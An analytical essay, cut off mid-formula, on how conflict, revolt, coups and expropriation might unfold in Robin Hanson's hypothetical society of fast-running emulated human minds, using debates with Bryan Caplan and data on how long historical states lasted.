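# Conflict and revolt in societies of emulated minds

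## Emulated minds and the society they might form

An emulated mind, or em, is a human brain that runs as software. A laboratory would scan a particular person's brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model would talk, remember, work and worry like the person scanned. Ems are an old subject in science fiction. Philosophers have mostly asked whether such a mind would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original. A smaller literature is about how politics would change. An em could think a thousand times faster than a biological human, so a society of ems might go through centuries of conflict in a few months. Its revolts, coups and wars might seem almost continuous to anyone watching at human speed. Slow-running ems and ems retired on their savings might keep the society more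 stable, if they had the means.

Nobody has made an em. The most detailed account of a world full of them is the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). Carl Shulman, Bryan Caplan, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg have argued over particular points, but little else has been written, so most of the evidence about conflict has to come from human history.

Whether human history counts as evidence about ems depends on what sort of copy an em is. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. Both match a system's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation can use any method. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood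 memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. If ems are emulations in this sense, they grow angry or loyal for the same reasons people do, and what historians know about slave revolts and civil wars is at least relevant to them. Hanson assumes this. In his scenario, brains remain too complex and too poorly understood to redesign, so ems have human minds with only a limited set of tweaks.

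### Copying, speed and saved states

Anyone with an em's file and spare hardware can copy the em. The copy starts with the original's memories and habits, and the two then diverge. All copies descended from one scanned human form a clan. A spur is a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an em economy, often on tasks that take about an hour of subjective time.

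Spurs may accept being ended without resistance. Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as an afternoon they chose not to remember, rather than as a death. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) adds a selection argument that, whether or not this view is correct, the ems who hold it will volunteer for copying and so fill the jobs. That seems right about ems' attitudes when they volunteer, but nobody has evidence on how a spur would feel when its hour is nearly up.

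An em's speed is how fast its mind runs relative to a biological human. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at one-thousandth. By Hanson's estimate, hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. To borrow a figure from Slate Star Codex, if a year of hardware at human speed costs $100, a milli-em costs ten cents a year. By the same rule, a kilo-em costs $100,000 a year. A fixed budget therefore buys the same total amount of thinking however the buyer divides it, whether as one kilo-em or as a thousand ems at human speed. A government or a rich clan can also pay to think faster than its rivals.

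Because minds run at such different speeds, the calendar date no longer shows how much time each has experienced. Objective time is calendar time, and subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. A kilo-em that runs for one objective day experiences about two years and nine months of subjective time, and one that runs for an objective year experiences a thousand years.

A computer can also save an em's state and restart it later. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to archive a copy at least every five subjective minutes, which for a kilo-em is about a third of an objective second. If a running em is destroyed but its archived copy survives, it loses only a few minutes of experience. Threats of death are therefore much less effective against an em with a safe backup, and whoever controls the archives gains power. An employer could in principle restart a disaffected worker from a copy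 saved before the worker became disaffected. Hanson also expects most ems to fear that someone will steal a copy of their mind and enslave or torture it.

### Hanson's baseline scenario

Hanson assumes that cheap emulations exist and applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to work out what their society would be like. Where several outcomes look about equally likely, he tends to pick the simplest to analyse. He calls the result a baseline from which others can explore variations.

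Most of the scenario follows from what happens to wages. A firm that wants a thousand programmers can copy one excellent em programmer instead of finding a thousand people. Skilled workers become as plentiful as the hardware that runs them, and competition pushes their pay down towards a subsistence wage, which barely covers the hardware, energy and cooling an em needs. Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall within about a factor of four of that cost once a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs. Such ems are poor but not hungry or cold. They live in comfortable virtual worlds and work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day.

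The wage argument depends on enough ems being willing to copy themselves into new openings, and on ems not having organised to avoid competing with one another. Both conditions appear in a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced on the economics site Econlib. The second is a strong assumption in a world where a few clans supply most of the labour, because a handful of clans that agreed to limit their numbers would be a very effective union. Hanson replies that worldwide limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

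The same competition determines who gets copied. In the book, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as "John". In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson put the number at "the best few hundred humans". Either way, a population of billions or more would consist largely of copies of very few people.

These ems crowd into a few dense cities because the speed of light limits how quickly they can communicate over a distance. Hanson sets the typical em speed near 1,000 times human speed. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, so an em at that speed (a kilo-em) takes a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels about 30 kilometres. A signal making a round trip in that time can reach 15 kilometres, which Hanson gives as the limit for kilo-ems who want to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable lag. Within that distance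 they need not travel to meet, which removes most of the congestion that holds back the growth of human cities. He also expects speeds to clump into classes, each about eight times faster than the one below, with higher status for faster ems.

Factories can make workers as quickly as machines, so the em economy doubles every few weeks to a month, compared with about every fifteen years today. Caplan, for one, disputes that growth would be anywhere near that fast. The era lasts one or two objective years, which a typical em experiences as a millennium or two. Hanson does not claim to foresee what follows. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, so they live on their investments, away from the em cities, and hold a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy. Humans who own nothing are, in the book's words, "likely to starve".

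### How far to trust the forecast

Hanson puts the chance that his exact scenario comes true at "much less than one in a thousand", as quoted in Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Hanson expects the analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and to at least 10 percent whether or not they do. Dividing the second figure by the first, a step Hanson does not take, suggests that in 2016 he gave the assumptions about a one in three chance of holding. This estimate is rough because both figures are minimums.

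Others are harsher. Caplan, in a second post for Econlib (2016), argued that buyers would copy the most docile people and treat them as slaves, in which case at least 90 percent of the book's details are wrong. Seth Baum criticized the book's method in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), a review for the journal *Futures*. He praised the book as by far the most detailed description of an em world and welcomed its use of social science, but found some of the extrapolation strained. For instance, the book cites a press article about the size of Amazon's data centres to show that ems would gather in cities. He also saw Hanson's own tastes in the long passages on prediction markets, a betting-based way of making decisions that Hanson has promoted for years. And he thought the book was far too optimistic in expecting humans to keep their wealth, since much smarter ems could trick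 or threaten them out of it.

In *Baum on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that economists understand fairly well why economic activity clusters, and that clever people have never taken everything from the rest. His argument about cities is stronger than Baum's, because Baum had criticised the citation but not the mechanism. The complaint about taste is harder to answer. Hanson's defence is that a more competitive world would adopt better social institutions as well as better machines. Slate Star Codex calls that a dangerous assumption for a forecaster, and compares it with a prediction from 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. This criticism matters most for the study of conflict, because an em society with excellent courts and well-designed voting would have many ways to settle disputes without violence, while one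 with ordinary human institutions would have only the ways people have now.

### How close anyone is to an em

Emulation of a human brain is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain only if it captures more than 90 percent of the neurons at once, and by that standard no laboratory has recorded a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal. Researchers have come closest with the larval zebrafish, recording about 80 percent of the brain, and with a roundworm, recording about half of its neurons.

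Maps of the wiring have got further. Researchers make them from dead tissue cut into extremely thin slices. The largest so far, which Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many. The best map of human brain tissue at the level of single synapses covers one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. As of 2025, people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

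Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that even a complete map, which gives the number of connections between neurons, lacks the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. The gap became public in March 2026, when the head of a startup, Eon Systems, posted that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. A model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, with learning largely missing, sends a few signals to a virtual body whose controllers can already make it walk. Critics replied in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* that a few simple rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) could replace the brain model without much changing the video. Within weeks, another team had used a network based on a worm's wiring to drive a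 virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

Projects with grander names come no closer to emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a planned "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model that the Stanford team will train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Functional MRI, one of the project's two main methods, cannot pick out single neurons, so the result would be a simulation in the sense given above.

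Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, so em workers would be in demand. AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has made that assumption out of date, while no one has yet emulated a fly's brain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, emulation is likely this century "unless other forms of AI are created first", and it now looks more likely that they will be. Hanson's 10 percent should therefore come down. Any argument about conflict among ems concerns what would happen if a large society of them existed and did most of the world's work.

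### Revolt, coup, war and expropriation

"Instability" covers events with different causes. A revolt is a collective attempt from below to overthrow rulers or owners by force, like the rising of enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1791. It requires many people with a grievance, each of whom has to believe that enough others will join. Subsistence wages might give emulated minds a grievance, and copies of one person might find it unusually easy to guess what the others will do.

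In a coup, a small group already inside the state or its security forces seizes power, as Chile's military commanders did when they overthrew the elected president in 1973. Mass support can help the plotters, but they can succeed without it if they hold the right posts. In an em city, one trusted clan might hold many of those posts.

War is organised fighting between states or, in a civil war, between armed sides within one. Why leaders fight when they could strike a bargain is a puzzle, and the answer may have little to do with how content their subjects are. In Hanson's scenario, states would mostly be cities, each with its population and archives packed into a small space, so a single successful attack could destroy a great deal.

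Expropriation is the taking of property from its owners without their consent or fair payment. It can happen without any fighting, since a legislature can do it by majority vote. Biological humans and slow retirees would be exposed to it even in a city that never had a revolt, because they would own property and could hardly react in time to defend it. A coup, however, might not affect them at all if the new rulers wanted to keep investors calm.

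## How mind speed changes the pace of conflict

Kilo-ems would live through the 69 years of the Soviet Union (1922 to 1991) in 25 days of calendar time, and through the decade between the fall of the Bastille and Napoleon's coup in less than four days. Euvoluntary Exchange's *The Em Who Was Thursday* (2016), a blog post about Hanson's book, imagines slow observers watching "empires that rise and fall in the span of a single breath". Taken literally, that is far too fast. A breath of about four seconds would feel like a little over an hour to a kilo-em, and less than seven weeks even to an em running at a million times human speed.

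Dividing historical durations by a thousand is correct only if every part of a conflict speeds up as much as the minds in it. Some parts would, but others depend on how quickly the economy grows or how quickly anyone can build, move and destroy physical things, and faster thinking speeds those up much less.

### Three clocks

Ems think and interact in subjective time. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, can hold a grudge for a subjective month in 44 minutes. A plotter who needs a subjective year to find allies and test their loyalty can do so in under nine hours. A generation of 30 subjective years passes in 11 days and can bring a new ideology or the loss of those who remember the last war. Distance adds little delay. A light signal takes about 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return, which is a little over two subjective minutes for a kilo-em,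 so plotters on different continents could still correspond. Some acts of force in an em city also run on subjective time because they consist only of computation. These include revoking an official's access, halting a rival's process and rewriting the ownership register.

How fast wealth and power shift depends on how fast the economy doubles. Suppose two em cities start at the same size, and one doubles every month while the other grows at four-fifths of that rate. After five months, the first city is twice the size of the second. With today's fifteen-year doubling time, the same proportional difference in growth rates would take 75 years to have that effect, which is 180 times as long. But kilo-ems in the slower-growing city experience those five months as more than four centuries, so their leaders have much longer to notice the decline and bargain.

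Faster minds do not speed up the physical processes involved in building, transport and destruction. Builders usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its design strength, which is about 77 years to a kilo-em. An hour's drive lasts six subjective weeks. Hanson expects physical transport across even one city to seem very slow to kilo-ems, who would therefore make most things locally. Tiny bodies would help only over tiny distances. He estimates that a body suited to a kilo-em's reflexes would be about a millimetre tall. It would take steps a thousandth as long as a person's, a thousand times as often, and so would move at a person's walking pace. A saboteur with such a body could cross a metre of machinery in about 12 subjective minutes, but a kilometre of open ground would take it more than eight subjective days.

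Most conflicts involve several kinds of steps, and as minds speed up, the steps that don't speed up with them soon take most of the time. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) states that, in economies, the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a complicated process limits its speed. The same reasoning applies to a revolt. Suppose a historical revolt took two years, and 1 percent of that time, about a week, went to physical work such as moving weapons and seizing buildings. Kilo-ems would get through the other 99 percent in about 17 hours, but the physical work would still take a week. The whole revolt would take about eight days, roughly 90 times as fast as the original. If physical work had made up 10 percent of the original revolt, the kilo-ems' revolt would be only about ten times as fast.

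Nobody knows what that fraction would be among ems. It is probably close to zero for a coup by officials who already hold the access codes, and large for a war to destroy another city's hardware.

### How growth would feel to a kilo-em

Hanson's working figure for the doubling time of the em economy is one month. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, experiences about 83 years in that month, so the economy grows by about 0.8 percent per subjective year. Today's economy, which Hanson says doubles every fifteen years, grows by 4.7 percent a year. Growth that looks explosive from outside would therefore seem slow to the ems who work in that economy. The table gives the same calculation for other doubling times.

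| Doubling time | Subjective years per doubling for a kilo-em | Growth per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 19 | 3.7% |
| 1 month | 83 | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 250 | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 15 years | 15,000 | 0.005% |

Even if the economy doubled every week, a kilo-em would see less growth in a subjective year than people see in a year now.

In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a typical em would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, because its early training would then stay useful throughout. Ems running at less than 1,000 times human speed would find their jobs changing before their careers ended. If the economy doubled monthly, an em at human speed would see it grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The typical speed is uncertain. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, puts it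 between 250 and 4,000 times human speed and suggests that it may slowly fall as cities spread and signals take longer to cross them. With monthly doubling, the economy would grow 3.4 percent per subjective year at the low end of that range and 0.2 percent at the high end.

One common explanation of upheaval is that the economy changes faster than people and institutions can adapt. This explanation is weak for kilo-ems but much stronger for biological humans and slow retirees, who would see the whole world remade several times in a year. Growth might also be uneven, since *Variations* predicts that the em economy will fluctuate more than today's because so much of it is concentrated in a few cities. Slow growth does not guarantee peace either. By Hanson's figures, farming economies grew about 0.07 percent a year, doubling about once every thousand years, yet farming societies had many wars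 and revolts.

It is also unclear whether the largest political cycles would scale with the era's doubling time or with subjective time. In Overcoming Bias' *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson pairs each past era with the cycle people discuss most when writing its history: ice ages about every 100,000 years for foragers, the rise and fall of empires over two to three centuries for farmers, and the business cycle of roughly five years for industry. Each cycle, he writes, lasts a quarter to a third of its era's doubling time, so the main cycle of the em era might last about a week, or 19 subjective years for a kilo-em. If empires instead rise and fall on subjective time, the old cycle of two to three centuries would take kilo-ems between 73 and 110 days, at least ten times as long.

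Hanson's pattern is too weak a basis for choosing between them. It rests on three cases, and he writes that he has "no idea why" it holds. The ice ages follow changes in the Earth's orbit, which had nothing to do with how fast foragers multiplied. They also fit the pattern badly, because the ice-age cycle of 100,000 years is only two-fifths of the 250,000 years the forager population took to double.

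### Why faster minds add little to growth

Hanson denies that faster thinking would make the economy grow proportionally faster. He derives the monthly doubling time from other evidence, without using mind speed. If growth did increase in proportion to mind speed, kilo-ems would find life as changeable as people do now.

Part of that evidence is about factories. In a passage Caplan quotes in his June 2016 critique for Econlib, Hanson starts from 3D printers that can print about half their own components in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if the other half could be made as fast, or in five weeks if the other half took ten times as long.

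The rest is a projection from history. The move from foraging to farming cut the economy's doubling time from 250,000 years to 1,000, and the move to industry cut it to 15, so growth sped up by factors of 250 and about 67. Hanson projected a third jump of similar size in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In the passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he expects growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold and the economy to double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Those figures do not match, because 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. A month is near the fast end of that range, and a week is outside it.

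Such growth depends on factories that make workers as well as machines. In a talk on the book, Hanson said that adding many more machines helps little if the number of people stays the same. Factory-made workers would remove that limit even if every em ran at human speed.

Faster minds add little to innovation because the cost of running a mind rises in proportion to its speed, so the same money buys no more thinking. More thinking would also not produce proportionally more innovation. Hanson says that, where it has been measured, progress in a field rises roughly with the square root of the number of people working on it, so a thousandfold increase in effort would yield about 32 times the progress. He adds that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that countries that spend more on research do not grow noticeably faster. Some work also has to wait for physical processes,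 though laboratories can partly make up for this by spending more.

The square-root figure is based on adding researchers, and Hanson also applies it to speeding them up, which may not be justified. A thousand researchers working in parallel must wait for one another's results, while one researcher running a thousand times faster can build on each result immediately. Speed may therefore help more than numbers in fields where each idea depends on the one before. If so, the em economy would double in less than a month, but even if it doubled every week, it would grow less per subjective year than today's economy does.

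### Whether bottlenecks rule out monthly doubling

Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim" and argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it. Zoning rules alone might be enough, he said, and even the countries friendliest to business have many other regulations. Natural resources and good locations would run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, and he wrote in a later summary for Econlib that the economy will never double in a year.

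In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry, which obstacles delayed but did not prevent. He expects regulation to delay the em economy too, and describes what happens after that delay. He also asked whether such obstacles could last when the first city or nation to remove them might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered, also on Econlib, that doubling the economy every month requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He thought one-in-a-million odds of monthly doubling were generous even if ems exist, and predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

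Such long odds are hard to defend because growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice, as Hanson noted in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias. But two cases are a small sample, and neither shows that power stations, mines and cooling systems can double every month.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It also concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, and lists physical bottlenecks among the unsettled questions. In this research, "explosive" usually means more than 30 percent a year, and at 30 percent the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. An economist can therefore expect explosive growth and still reject the claim that the economy would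 double every month.

Conversable Economist's argument is strongest where a technology replaces only part of the economy. Its example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so even free software could add only a limited amount to output. But ems, by assumption, can do nearly any job a human can. This removes most skill bottlenecks and leaves physical and legal ones. In a comment under Caplan's summary, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which part of the infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year. Caplan's list of bottlenecks does not identify such a part, but it gives good reasons to expect a doubling time longer than a month.

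If the em economy took longer to double, the em world would look calmer from outside only in some respects. With a doubling time of 15 years, 500 generations of kilo-ems would pass during each doubling. Wealth and power would barely shift within an em's lifetime, but ems would still quarrel, plot and replace their leaders at a thousand times the human pace. They might, however, choose to run more slowly. If the economy doubled once a year, an em running at about 100 times human speed could fit a century-long career into one doubling, and conflicts that run on subjective time would slow down in proportion.

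### A small risk in every generation

The best-known argument about speed and conflict comes from Caplan's critique. Hanson had written that biological humans might become the retirees of the em world, and that ems might leave their property alone for some of the reasons people now leave retirees' property alone. Caplan answered that ems experience millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be "around 40%".

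Caplan does not show how he got from one figure to the other. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humans, the chance that at least one generation in 100 does so is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 percent, so he must have had about 100 generations in mind. At 30 years each, they fill 3,000 subjective years, which ems would live through in one calendar year only at about 3,000 times human speed. That is within Hanson's range but well above his typical figure. At 1,000 times human speed, a year holds about 33 generations, and the risk is 1 − 0.995^33, or 15 percent.

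Even the 30-year length of a generation is a guess. Children would be rare among ems and most new ems would be copies of adults, so the human interval between parents and children would not set the length of a generation. If a generation means a career of about a century, kilo-ems go through ten generations in a calendar year, and the risk falls to 5 percent.

The general formula avoids this problem by using a rate per subjective year in place of a chance per generation. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant h per subjective year, ems run at speed s, and T objective years pass, the chance that the event happens at least once is

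P = 1 − e^(−h × s × T)

where e is about 2.718. When the result is small, it is close to h × s × T, so doubling the speed roughly doubles the risk. As the risk approaches certainty, extra speed adds less and less. Caplan's 0.5 percent per 30-year generation is a hazard of about 0.00017 per subjective year. For kilo-ems over an em era of two objective years, it gives a risk of 28 percent. To keep the risk below 1 percent over those two years, the chance per generation would have to be less than about one in 6,600.

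Multiplying by speed in this way makes sense only for causes that run on subjective time. Suppose the same 0.5 percent were the chance per doubling of the economy. With twelve doublings in a year, the yearly risk would be about 6 percent. If it were the chance per objective year, because expropriation depended on some slow physical operation, the yearly risk would be 0.5 percent however fast the ems ran. When independent causes run on different clocks, their contributions add up in the exponent:

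P = 1 − e^(−(h × s × T + k × T/D + m × T))

D is the doubling time in objective years, k is the hazard per doubling, and m is the hazard per objective year. Only the first of the three terms contains the speed of the minds.

Caplan in effect attributes the whole risk to that term. This seems about right for shares and bank deposits, since ems could debate, vote on and carry out a seizure without moving anything physical. It is less convincing for land and houses far from the em cities, which somebody would have to go and occupy.

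### Whether generations are independent draws

Caplan also assumes that each generation faces the same 0.5 percent risk of expropriation, whatever happened in earlier generations. But the 0.5 percent could be an average over very different societies. Suppose half of all possible em societies have institutions that always prevent expropriation, and the other half have a 1 percent risk in each generation. An observer who does not know which kind of society will arise should still put the risk in the first generation at 0.5 percent. Over 100 generations, however, the risk is half of 1 − 0.99^100, or 32 percent, compared with 39 percent under Caplan's assumption. Over 33 generations, the two figures are almost the same, at 14 and 15 percent.

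The two models' predictions diverge over longer periods. After 500 generations, the cumulative risk is 92 percent under the constant-risk model but only 50 percent under the mixture, where it can go no higher because half of the societies are permanently safe. Under the mixture, a record of peace is also evidence that a society is safe. After 100 generations without expropriation, the chance that the society is one of the safe ones rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the expected risk in the next generation falls from 0.5 to about 0.27 percent.

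A more lopsided mixture changes the yearly figure drastically. If 95 percent of possible societies are safe and the other 5 percent have a 10 percent risk per generation, the average risk per generation again starts at 0.5 percent. After 100 generations the total risk is only 5 percent, because nearly all the dangerous societies have expropriated their humans by then and the safe ones never will.

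Because so few clans supply most of the workers, each new generation of ems would largely consist of the same personalities as the last, whereas a human society gets a new mixture with every generation of children. If one generation of ems is inclined to respect property, the next probably will be too, but if it is not, humans may lose everything in the first few weeks.

Even if ems had similar personalities, the risk would change if their circumstances did, and Caplan expects those circumstances to get worse. In his later summary, he argues that within a few of their own generations ems would develop a separate identity and separate social networks, while humans would still own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to production. If the risk per generation rose steadily from zero to 1 percent over 100 generations, the cumulative risk would still be about 40 percent, but it would be only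 12 percent over the first 50, so a few peaceful months at the start would be poor evidence of safety.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Caplan's ten objections point by point, but he did not engage with this calculation. He put it among six objections that he considered mainly about his language. He wrote that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give, and that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He added that even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what would follow. Caplan asked in his rejoinder, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?" When Hanson later summarized the debate, he listed Caplan's three main points as growth, docility and slavery, and left out the risk of expropriation.

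Caplan overstated his result in the rejoinder when he wrote that humans were "likely to be wiped out" within a year. His calculation gave a 40 percent chance that they would lose their property, which they might survive. He offered the calculation to show what follows if ems are as human as Hanson supposes. He himself expects people to copy only docile minds, which would pose no serious threat.

Hanson could have replied that generations of copies are not independent or, more importantly, that Caplan had given no evidence for his figure of 0.5 percent per generation. If the figure were 0.01 percent, the yearly risk from kilo-ems would be about 0.3 percent, and if it were 5 percent, the yearly risk would be over 80 percent. Nobody has observed a generation of ems, so any estimate of the hazard has to start from human societies, where historians have at least measured how long states last.

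## How long states last and whether unrest comes in cycles

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) examined 41 empires from about 3000 BCE to 600 CE and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Kilo-ems think at 1,000 times human speed, so if their states lasted as many subjective years, the average one would exist for about 80 calendar days.

Lifespans varied widely around the average. According to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, they roughly follow the pattern that a constant hazard produces. An empire of any age had about a 0.45 percent chance of ending in the next year, so a 300-year-old empire was in no more danger than a 20-year-old one. This means most states end before the average age and a few last far longer. Half of all kilo-em states would be gone within 56 days, and about 1 percent would survive a full calendar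 year.

These figures are less reliable than they appear. The lifespans in the table that Discover Magazine reprints average 215 years, the figure Arbesman also gave in an article quoted by the blog Afflictor. One entry, the 1,000 years of Elam in what is now Iran, adds about 20 years to the average. The table also has fewer very short lifespans than a constant hazard would produce. Eight or nine of the 41 empires would have ended within 50 years, but only two did. Young empires may have been safer, or those that fell quickly may have left too little trace to be listed.

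Larger samples give similar results. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, analysed 168 empires and found a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. If the hazard were constant, meaning that an empire's risk of ending did not change with age, the same mean would give a median of 207. Ciliberti found no statistically significant departure from a constant hazard, but notes that this does not prove the hazard is constant. The test was also lenient, because it used a mean estimated from the same data.

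Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, fitted a constant 0.35 percent yearly risk of ending to 87 farming civilisations. Harper gives their half-life as about 82 years, which must be a mistake, since that risk implies 198 years. The result is not independent of Arbesman's, because Harper's list of civilisations grew out of Arbesman's work. Kilo-em states would last an average of 109 days based on Ciliberti's mean, or 104 days based on Harper's rate.

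### Whether states weaken with age

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *PNAS* in 2023. They used the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE to estimate how a state's risk of ending changed with age. The risk rose for about the first 200 years and then levelled off, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar result from a second database of 291 polities. Members of the team write in Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* that the trend remained when they excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived.

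The hazard may be constant only for states that have already lasted two centuries. Suppose the yearly risk that a state ends rises in a straight line from zero at its founding to 0.76 percent at age 200, then stays there. The average lifespan is again 220 years, but states end at different ages than they would under a constant hazard.

| Age in subjective years | Calendar time for kilo-ems | States surviving, constant hazard | States surviving, rising hazard |
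|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 days | 80% | 95% |
| 100 | 37 days | 63% | 83% |
| 200 | 73 days | 40% | 47% |
| 400 | 146 days | 16% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The rising hazard would matter most at the start of an em era, when all em cities would be about the same age. Few of their governments would fall in the first month, but more than a third would fall between day 37 and day 73. With a constant hazard, more would fall in the first month and the collapses would be more spread out.

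Scheffer suspects that older states recover more slowly from each shock, until one shock ends them. Resilience gives the example of the Pueblo societies in what is now the southwestern United States, which went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. Scheffer told Resource that such data do not exist for most premodern states. The lifespans alone cannot show why the risk rises, and they may not show when it stops rising. Fragile states tend to fall first, which leaves the sturdier ones and lowers the measured risk among old states. Individual states could therefore keep weakening after 200 years without the averages showing it.

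A separate problem is deciding when a state has ended. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes how he built the database that Scheffer's team used. In that database, a state can end through full collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or just a new dynasty after a coup. An average of 80 days would therefore be the time between regime changes, many of which might hardly disturb an ordinary em at work.

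The lists also differ in which states they include. Elam lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's, while Kemp left it out, along with 29 other polities whose dates or statehood were too doubtful. Ciliberti counts the Roman and Byzantine empires as one, but each Chinese dynasty separately. Such choices can change the shape of the hazard at old ages, where every list has few cases. Ciliberti also reports a more basic objection from the historian Susan Reynolds, who argued that the Roman, British and Mongol empires have so little in common that grouping them invites false analogies. In reply, Ciliberti adopts a working definition of an empire as a ruling polity with others subordinate to it, and compares only how long empires lasted and how much territory they held. That is a fair answer for a study of lifespans, but it leaves out the causes of collapse.

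An average state lifespan of 220 years shrinks to 80 days for kilo-ems only if the causes of collapse speed up as much as the ems do. Quarrels over power would run on subjective time, but droughts and earthquakes would come no more often than before. Ciliberti suspects that large empires usually fell to a rare outside shock, such as a massive invasion, a climate crisis or a natural catastrophe. If half of the old risk of collapse came from nature, that half would almost vanish for kilo-ems, who would live through subjective centuries between natural disasters. Their states would then last about 160 days on average instead of 80.

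Premodern states also may not be a good guide to em states. Scheffer's team left out states after 1800, partly because many still exist and partly because modern states behave differently. Scheffer thinks technology and international trade may make modern states more stable. He also found that survival differed very little between forms of government. This is some evidence against the hope that better-designed institutions would save em states, although no premodern state had institutions like those Hanson proposes.

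### How pressure might build up

Some evidence suggests that accumulated tension matters less than people assume. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood and two colleagues studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Half the reigns ended within ten years, and a reign was equally likely to end in any given year, however long the emperor had ruled and whatever tensions had built up. But an emperor could die or lose the throne while the state carried on, so this is weak evidence about collapse.

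Structural-demographic theory holds that measurable tensions build up over generations. The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed it in 1991, and Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, developed it further. Turchin (2012) explains in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* how it works in a farming society. The population grows faster than the land's output, so prices rise and real wages fall. Poor people move to the towns, where food riots and wage protests become more common. Employers and landowners profit from the cheap labour, and more families grow rich enough to want high office. But the number of high offices hardly grows, so the extra candidates form rival factions. Turchin calls this surplus elite overproduction.

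Meanwhile, the state must pay for a larger army and bureaucracy at higher prices. It raises taxes, which people resist, and still runs out of money. Once it loses control of its soldiers, ambitious members of the elite can lead a discontented population against it, and central authority breaks down. The violence and disorder that follow reduce the population through deaths, emigration and fewer births. Wages recover, the number of would-be leaders falls, and the process can start again.

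Hunger therefore only partly explains why states collapse. Turchin considers elite overproduction the most reliable predictor of collapse. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) add that higher living standards do not end a period of unrest until elite overproduction is also reversed.

Goldstone combined these pressures in an index, which Turchin later adapted to the United States:

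political stress = mass mobilisation × elite competition × state distress

The three factors are

mass mobilisation = (1/w) × (share of people in cities) × (share of people in their twenties)

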